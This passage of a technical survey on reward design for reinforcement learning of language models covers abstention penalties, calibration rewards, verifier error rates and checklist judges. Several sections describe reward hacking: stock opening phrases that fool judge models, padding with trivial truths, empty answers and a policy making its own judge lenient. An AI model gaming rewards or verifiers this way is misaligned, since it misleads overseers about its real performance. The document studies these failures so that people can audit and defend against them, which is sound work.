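The simplest remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
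| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −L and "I don't know" earns 0. Adding L to every reward and dividing by 1 + L changes these to 1, 0 and L/(1 + L). GRPO computes the same advantages from either version.

The penalty can backfire early in training. At a success rate of 5% and L = 1, attempting a question earns −0.9 on average, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to solve anything. The same problem arose when empty programs earned more than real attempts at hard coding problems. A designer could avoid it by starting without a penalty and adding one once the success rate has risen.

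### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns next-token training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

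Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. The second part of the argument is that developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks and adds that learned reward models may give higher scores to long, confident answers.

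Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) They want this in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. Otherwise, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. If the question gives the threshold, one model can adapt to it and do best at every penalty level.

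The claim about the best strategy is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. A strategy that would maximize benchmark scores affects a model only to the extent that developers train or select for those scores. Kalai and colleagues also cite several post-training methods that reduced hallucinations while these benchmarks were in use. Experiments that change the reward itself give more direct evidence.

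### Adding a score for the stated confidence

An abstention threshold teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one number. Damani and colleagues have the model write a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, and reward it with

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², so if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

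2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That average is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1.

RLCR amounts to grading the model at every abstention threshold at once. Suppose a grader picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the model as answering only if q is above t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer earns −t, and an abstention earns 0. These are the scores that Kalai and colleagues propose, multiplied by 1 − t. The average score over all thresholds is cq − q²/2, which is half of RLCR's reward.

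On hard questions, the formula may give a model that is honest about its low chances less incentive to find the right answer, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one. When q = 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under a pass/fail reward. Doubling the weight on correctness would raise the difference to 1 + 2q without changing the best confidence to state.

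### Why the log score can reward a wrong answer

Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules, and it might seem that any of them would do. Log loss does not. If it replaces squared error, an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, because the model has correctly predicted that it will fail. The deliberate error pays better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

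More weight on correctness shrinks this range but can't remove it. With a weight of 5, a deliberate error still has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 1.8%. Damani and colleagues prove that the weight must be at least as large as the biggest possible gap between the penalties for a right answer and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence q. For squared error, that gap is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a weight of 1 is just enough. For log loss, the gap grows without limit as q approaches 0. Restricting the stated confidence to between 1% and 99% would cap it at about 4.6.

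Damani and colleagues built a small task to see whether a model would find this loophole. The model had to predict which of five options would come up next after seeing at most five earlier draws, and the prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. With log loss, the model learned to answer −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With squared error, it reached 34.4% accuracy, and its stated confidence was off by 0.02 on average.

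The log version didn't collapse on real questions that require several facts. It scored 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. The toy prompt had pointed out the loophole, whereas here the model would have had to discover it by sampling. The loophole is a real risk, but a training run may never find it.

A bounded score also fails if the reward leaves out correctness. When Damani and colleagues rewarded an RLVR-trained model only for low squared error, it learned to give empty answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the text about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

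### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with paragraphs to read. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The verifier checked for an exact match with the reference answer. They trained with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per question, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

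The table also gives results on six datasets from other domains. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The ranking score is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other domains: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
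|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
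| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of 0.37, which is what the RLVR model has. The abstention reward improved on this only slightly, as one would expect from a signal with a single threshold. (Damani and colleagues told that model never to abstain during the test, so that they could compare its confidence with the others'.)

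RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 is impressive, but it makes the model look better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than it is. Stating 62% confidence for every question would bring that error to about zero without separating right answers from wrong ones at all. The average squared error of the confidence is a stricter measure, and RLCR's 0.21 is a modest improvement on the 0.235 that the constant forecast would get. The ordinary RLVR model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, at 0.72 against 0.69. Those probabilities were on the wrong scale, but a simple correction using labelled data might have fixed that for HotpotQA and would have been a useful baseline.

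The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing that analysis from RLCR raised its error, but only to 0.09, and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Outside HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half of RLVR's but still large. When the model gave incompatible answers to the same question across samples, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1. Averages over datasets can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, RLVR looked well calibrated because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

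RLCR's advantage over a separate confidence model disappeared in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the separate model ranked answers better. RLVR's calibration error was 0.26. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR. In other domains, RLCR scored 50.9% and RLVR scored 52.5%.

Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up on 500 solutions with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This produced the best calibration in mathematics (0.08) and in other domains (0.18), but accuracy in other domains dropped to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from a formatting habit.

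### A less favourable rerun

Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR as a baseline in *RL-ARC*. Their method also asks the model for its confidence r that the reasoning is sound, and subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's reward. The penalty is proportional to (q − r)² for a right answer and to r² for a wrong one. It is meant to stop the model from claiming high confidence in an answer it reached by doubtful steps.

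The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems.

| Starting model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | Calibration error, RLVR | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

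RLCR again improved calibration in all three models, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points on the Llama model, contrary to the claim that RLCR does not reduce it. RLCR might do better with more tuning, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. But in all four of Damani and colleagues' own direct comparisons, which included OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models, RLCR was also less accurate than RLVR on the training domain, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. One cause could be RLCR's weaker incentive to answer correctly when confidence is low, and none of these studies tested a larger weight on correctness.

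Lee and Lee found that, in other domains, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR for the Qwen3 and Llama models but less accurate for Qwen2.5. Any loss of accuracy therefore seems to occur mainly on the kind of question used in training.

RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy, but its reward no longer favours exactly honest confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the chance of being right is 50%, the best answer confidence is 0.4 and the best reasoning confidence is 0.2. With only one penalty, the model can avoid it by setting its reasoning confidence either to 0 or equal to its answer confidence, depending on which penalty is kept, and the best answer confidence returns to 0.5.

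This bias towards caution could make RL-ARC look better on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, but it probably isn't the main source of the improvement. In Lee and Lee's tests on other domains, the penalty on wrong answers alone gave a calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.16 for both penalties and 0.20 for neither. The reward also doesn't check the reasoning. The model learns to predict r from whether its final answers turn out right.

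### Subtracting the probability from the reward

Some models don't need to write their confidence down. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, train a model that chooses from a list of options and outputs a probability for each. They normally train it with cross-entropy plus the Brier score, but in one experiment they switched to a reward after 200 supervised steps. The model sampled 32 answers to each question from its own probabilities, and each answer a earned

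d(a) − p(a)

where d(a) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and p(a) is the probability the model gave to a.

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and option A is right for 70% of them and option B for 30%. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, sampling A earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and sampling B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training moves probability from A to B. At 0.7 and 0.3, both average rewards are zero and the probabilities stop changing. A pass/fail reward would have kept raising A's probability until it reached 1.

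The general proof takes one line. The average policy-gradient update is the sum of each option's reward times ∇p(a), which here is

Σ (d(a) − p(a)) × ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − d(a))²

The sum on the right is the Brier score, so each update reduces that score on average. This works only because the training program treats the reward as a fixed number. If the program also differentiated the p(a) inside the reward, training would lead to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. The average reward is higher at those probabilities (0.02) than at the honest ones (0), so it is a poor measure of progress.

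Gan and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would magnify the tiny rewards of a model that is nearly certain. For example, if there are two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the possible rewards are +0.01 and −0.01.

Over three runs, the rewarded version averaged 71.7% on about 10,000 test questions and the supervised version 72.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The rewarded version had a lower calibration error, 0.076 against 0.093. But when a question's key evidence was missing, it gave a confident answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the supervised version. Dividing the supervised model's internal scores by a single number fitted on separate labelled data cut its calibration error to 0.026, a much larger improvement than the rewarded version showed.

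The method suits a model that can read the probability of each option directly. A model that writes out its reasoning first may reach the same answer through many lines of reasoning, and its probability for that answer after one line can be close to 1 even when another line would have led to a different answer. RLCR avoids this problem by having the model write out its confidence, which takes a few more tokens.

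Both rewards train the model to predict whether the verifier will accept its answer. If exact match rejects "Marie Skłodowska Curie", a model that gives this answer gets the highest reward by stating low confidence, even though the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because verifier errors could make training unstable. A designer who wants honest confidence therefore first has to make sure that the verifier judges answers correctly.

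## Auditing the reward: wrong verdicts and scores that can be gamed

A verifier can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Exact match rejects "Marie Skłodowska Curie" if the reference answer is "Marie Curie", and a test suite accepts a program that just stores the answers to the tests. A model may also be able to raise a graded score by changing the length or style of its output, even if the output gets no better or gets worse. The harm depends partly on how often these errors occur, but more on whether the model can learn to cause them.

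### How error rates shrink the reward

Call the share of wrong outputs that the verifier passes the false pass rate, f, and the share of right outputs that it fails the false failure rate, m. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a right output earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The gap between them is

1 − f − m

If a checker passes 10% of wrong outputs and fails 20% of correct ones, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.7.

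Suppose each wrong output has a 10% chance of passing and each right one a 20% chance of failing. A policy with success rate p then has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.7p. This still rises with p, so the best policy is the same as with a perfect verifier, and the average REINFORCE update points in the same direction but is 70% as large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation. The 0.7 is the gap between the rates at which right and wrong outputs pass, and according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), whether training works depends on this gap. If it is positive, errors mostly slow learning, but if it is zero or negative, more computing power won't help and may make the policy worse.

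Verifier errors do more damage on hard questions. At a success rate of 1%, the verifier in the example correctly passes 0.8% of all rollouts and wrongly passes 9.9%, so only about 7% of the rewarded rollouts are right. The false passes cancel out on average, but they add noise and enlarge the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

The table shows GRPO's average push on the correct answer's internal score when groups are large and the question has one correct answer. Both faulty verifiers have a gap of 0.7.

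| Success rate | No errors | 30% false passes | 30% false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.015 |

False passes remove most of the training signal on hard questions, while false failures do the same on easy ones, where the model has little left to learn. This may be one reason why *Rate or Fate?* finds that high false pass rates often do more damage than high false failure rates when the gap in pass rate between correct and incorrect answers is the same.

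### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Real verifier errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose the 10% false pass rate comes entirely from one opening phrase. The verifier passes every output that starts with it, and a tenth of the starting model's wrong outputs do. The average error rates are the same as before, but an output with the phrase earns 1 whether or not its answer is right, while a right answer without it earns only 0.8 on average. The policy with the highest average reward therefore always uses the phrase, at which point the reward no longer favours right answers.

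Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as verifiers accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, draws the same distinction. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can learn to trigger cause training to plateau or collapse. Systematic errors on particular inputs, which the policy can't trigger, slowly reduce accuracy or do limited harm.

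Error rates also change with the model that writes the outputs. The review describes a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct responses on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. An audit of last month's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the error rates on the outputs the policy produces now.

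### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Researchers can study how verifier errors affect training by adding known errors to a reliable verifier. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does this for code by flipping unit-test results during training, then evaluating the trained models with the unaltered tests. The paper is optimistic about imperfect verifiers, but its controlled experiments draw new errors each time a prompt comes up, so the policy has no consistent error to exploit.

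Cai and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a false pass rate of 10% and a false failure rate of 20%, and tried two corrections. The first subtracts the false pass rate from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, the gap between the pass rates of right outputs (0.8) and wrong ones (0.1). A pass then counts as (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, so right outputs average 1 and wrong ones 0. The second correction gives a pass a weight of +0.2 and a failure −0.8. Right outputs then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so training works entirely by making wrong outputs less likely. Unlike the first, this correction requires the designer to know only the false failure rate.

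Both corrections brought results close to those of training without errors. But errors of this kind don't change the direction of the average update, so the corrections can't have helped by fixing it. Cai and colleagues bypass GRPO's usual normalization because it would completely cancel the first correction, and some of the improvement may come from bypassing it.

They also trained with real verifiers, including a rule-based checker that sometimes rejects equivalent answers, such as 12/36 for 1/3. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

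| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker, with a judge rechecking failures | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker, corrected for false failures | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

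Training with the judge gave worse results than training with the strict checker on all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Using a judge only to recheck rejected answers still lowered the average on three of the four. A judge that overturns wrong rejections will also overturn some correct ones, and the resulting false passes may have hurt training more than the recovered answers helped.

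Training can lower accuracy even when right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In a harsher test on the smallest Qwen model, right answers were marked wrong 5% of the time in standard formats and 45% of the time in riskier ones, such as decimals. Wrong answers were marked right 20% of the time in every format. Right answers still earned more on average in each format, but training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

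### Unit tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often unit tests can be wrong even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem description with the tests developers wrote for their own fix. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

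The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

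These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. The audit could also reveal little about false passes, because those would be among the tasks that models appear to solve.

In one task with narrow tests, the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A fix that gives this function another name fails before the tests run. If a model trained on this task wrote eight correct fixes and only one happened to use the expected name, GRPO would reinforce that fix and discourage the other seven. Training would then teach the model to guess or remember names. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its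 reasoning used knowledge of the project's release notes.

The problem persisted after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, using an automated pipeline that looks for flawed tasks by examining models' attempts and the records of their failures.

### No false claims against fewer false claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and no test suite can check them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for factual writing by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The binary reward is 1 if a larger model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. VeriScore, a graded reward, splits the response into claims and checks how many the pages support. The third reward is a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

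The table's second column gives the percentage of claims in long answers that were false. The third gives the percentage of short questions the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate which responses people would prefer.

| Model and reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
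|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge, 0 to 10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Judge, 0 to 10 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The paper's introduction reports that false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, but those figures are for biographies alone. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward and VeriScore reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts. However, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% of its starting value with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

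If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a model can easily raise it without correcting any errors. A response with seven true claims out of ten scores 0.7, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.85. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on VeriScore learned to write vague generalities and true but irrelevant statements. Under the binary reward, adding true claims does not raise the reward while any error remains.

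The binary reward has the opposite weakness, because it favours responses with fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a response with 30 claims has a 4% chance of being free of errors, a response with five claims has a 59% chance, and an empty response is always free of errors. When Chen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in one experiment, the model started writing short, uninformative answers. In the main experiment, the average number of claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

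These rewards differ in more than the number of values they can take. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the full binary reward, which helps explain the large drop in wrong short answers. Chen and colleagues also made VeriScore binary with a cutoff at 0.5, and it still lowered general quality. When the verifier used for the binary reward rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a pass/fail verdict, the results were worse, because the policy learned which styles the verifier scored higher. Their results therefore support a strict check of the whole response more than they support binary rewards in general.

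The later paper *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used both rewards as baselines for its own method and found much less difference. Its score combines the share of claims that evidence supports with the number of supported claims, up to a target. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
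| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward improved the two models that Chen and colleagues had used by much, and the two rewards were never more than 0.7 points apart. Differences in training data, settings or tuning are a more likely explanation than the different measure, because removing more than half of the claims while keeping nearly all the true ones would raise Luo and colleagues' score too. On all four models, imitation training on answers from which GPT-5 had removed unreliable material did better than either reward.

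### Judges and checklists

When an instruction has several requirements, a designer can ask a judge for one verdict on the whole response or a separate verdict on each requirement. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared both on instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Rules can check these requirements exactly, so the judge's error rates can be measured. The checklist reward, which uses the separate verdicts, is the share of requirements that the judge considers met.

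The table shows how often two judges passed correct and incorrect outputs, and how the models trained on the judges' verdicts scored on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The starting model scored 73.9% before this training.

| Judge and question | Right outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Gap | IFEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole response | 47.7% | 33.8% | 0.14 | 80.8% |
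| GPT-OSS-20B, each requirement | 87.3% | 28.3% | 0.59 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole response | 55.2% | 29.1% | 0.26 | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, each requirement | 86.0% | 28.8% | 0.57 | 85.0% |

The smaller judge's verdicts on whole responses were barely better than chance, yet training on them added almost seven points. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may have been sensible. For example, a judge might fail a list of science fiction books because it classifies *1984* as political fiction, while the rules check only the number of items and the closing phrase.

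Checklists helped with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one, which is consistent with checklists working by reducing noise in the judge's scores. Suppose an instruction has five requirements and the weaker judge makes independent errors on each. A fully correct response scores 0.87 on average, and one that misses a single requirement scores 0.76. This difference of 0.12 is slightly smaller than the 0.14 gap for a single verdict on the whole response, but the standard deviation is about 0.15 instead of about 0.5, so the checklist distinguishes the two responses much more reliably. The advantage shrinks if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every item.

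A drawback of checklists is that incomplete responses earn credit. Dash and colleagues prove that if this credit is small enough, a checklist gives a more accurate update for a wrong response than a single verdict does. With the same five requirements and error rates, their condition holds for a response that meets one or two requirements, but not for one that meets three or four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a checklist may still help when a response meets three or four.

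Even with a good judge, a poor checklist can limit how much the model improves. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the IFEval score was 75.1% with checklists that the starting model had written, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9% with the true requirements. Typical faults in the checklists were missing requirements and irrelevant items such as "Is the response engaging?".

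The worst result came when the policy judged its own outputs. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. The same weights wrote the responses and judged them, so training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. They prevented it by also training the model on correctly labelled judgments and penalizing approval of responses that had failed overall, and the best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Updates to the policy don't change a separate judge, although the policy can still exploit that judge's mistakes.

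### When a graded signal is mostly noise

A graded signal can also be harmless but add almost nothing. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. The reward for inserting a bug was −1 if the bug failed basic checks, −0.8 if it was valid but the model fixed it in all or none of its attempts, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeeded. This favoured hard but solvable bugs.

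Replacing this reward with a binary one, +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, barely changed how many real software problems the model could solve. Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too noisy and that a model can learn little from a single number about how to write a better bug.

Noise can make such a reward less sensitive to a bug's difficulty. By the formula, a bug that the solver fixes 20% of the time should earn 0.64, and one it fixes 40% of the time should earn 0.28. But a bug that the solver never fixes earns −0.8, and with only eight attempts per bug, this happens to the harder bug by chance 17% of the time. The average rewards become 0.34 and 0.25, so the difference shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09. The experiment tested only the reward for writing bugs. The reward for repairing them was binary throughout, so the result doesn't show whether partial credit helps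 a model write correct fixes.

### Which added rewards are safe

Partial credit adds something to the reward for a correct output, and the addition can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions can't. The designer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, and adds

γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

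to the reward for each step, where γ is the rate at which the task discounts later rewards. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose a coding agent works in steps, with γ = 1. The potential is 0 before the agent has a working program, 0.4 once the program runs, 0.8 when it passes eight of ten tests, 1 when it passes all ten, and 0 again after the agent submits.

| Step | Agent that submits after eight tests | Agent that passes all ten |
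|---|---|---|
| Program runs | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Eight tests pass | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| All ten pass | | +0.2 |
| Agent submits | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Total added | 0 | 0 |
| Final verdict | 0 | 1 |

The additions cancel because every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once. Their total is always Φ(end) − Φ(start), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same. Breaking the program and repairing it earns −0.4 and then +0.4, so the agent can't collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some task.

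Most partial credit lacks the guarantee because it is never subtracted later. A submitted program that passes eight of ten tests keeps its 0.8. A correct program still gets the most reward, but the ranking of other policies can change. For example, a policy that writes slow programs that pass most tests can score higher than one that tries the right method but only sometimes succeeds.

In ordinary RLVR, shaping that keeps the guarantee loses the benefit. Every token gets the reward of the whole rollout, so shaping would add the same total to each rollout on a prompt, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. A group in which every program fails would still have no effect on the weights. Shaping can help algorithms that give each step its own credit, because useful steps then receive some reward before the final verdict. But it can't correct a wrong verdict, so an agent that fools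 the verifier still gets a reward of 1.

### A short audit

Anyone about to train on a reward, or to trust a model trained on one, can check it as follows.

1. Collect recent rollouts from the policy, on easy and hard prompts. Have people grade a sample of passes and a sample of failures without seeing the verdicts.

2. Estimate both error rates, and take care with the denominators. Suppose the verifier passes 300 of 1,000 rollouts, and graders find 10 wrong outputs among 100 passes and 5 right ones among 100 failures. Scaling up gives 30 false passes among 695 wrong outputs and 35 false failures among 305 right ones. The rates are 4.3% and 11.5%, and the gap is 0.84. Repeat this for each type of prompt and answer format, because a good average can hide a format that almost always fails.

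3. Try to earn the reward without doing the task. Submit empty answers, programs that print a constant, stock opening phrases, very short responses and responses padded with obvious truths. Compare what they earn with the average for honest attempts. Fix any trick that earns more before training, because more training will only make the policy better at it.

4. For a graded score, show graders pairs of outputs and check whether the better one scores higher. Include pairs of a right output and a nearly right one, and pairs that differ only in length or style. If the score can't rank failures reliably, try a pass/fail version.

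5. Repeat the grading during training, and track output length and how often the model answers at all, since some search models have stopped giving answers partway through a run. If the reward rises while the graders' scores stay flat or fall, pause the run and read the highest-scoring outputs.

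## Testing what the trained model has kept and lost

A reward can pass an audit and still produce a model that has lost useful abilities, and accuracy on a single sample may not show the loss. Suppose one model always solves five problems out of ten and never solves the other five, while another solves each of the ten half the time. Both have a pass@1 (average accuracy with one sample per problem) of 50%. With eight samples per problem, the first model solves 50% of the problems and the second solves 99.6% on average.

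The second model is more useful to someone who can check several answers and keep a good one. It is also easier to train further, because RLVR requires the model to succeed at least occasionally.

### Many correct answers, one reward

If several outputs are correct, a pass/fail reward gives the same score to a model that always writes the same one and a model that sometimes writes each of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of which are correct.

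| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4, invalid | Output 5, invalid | Success rate | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |
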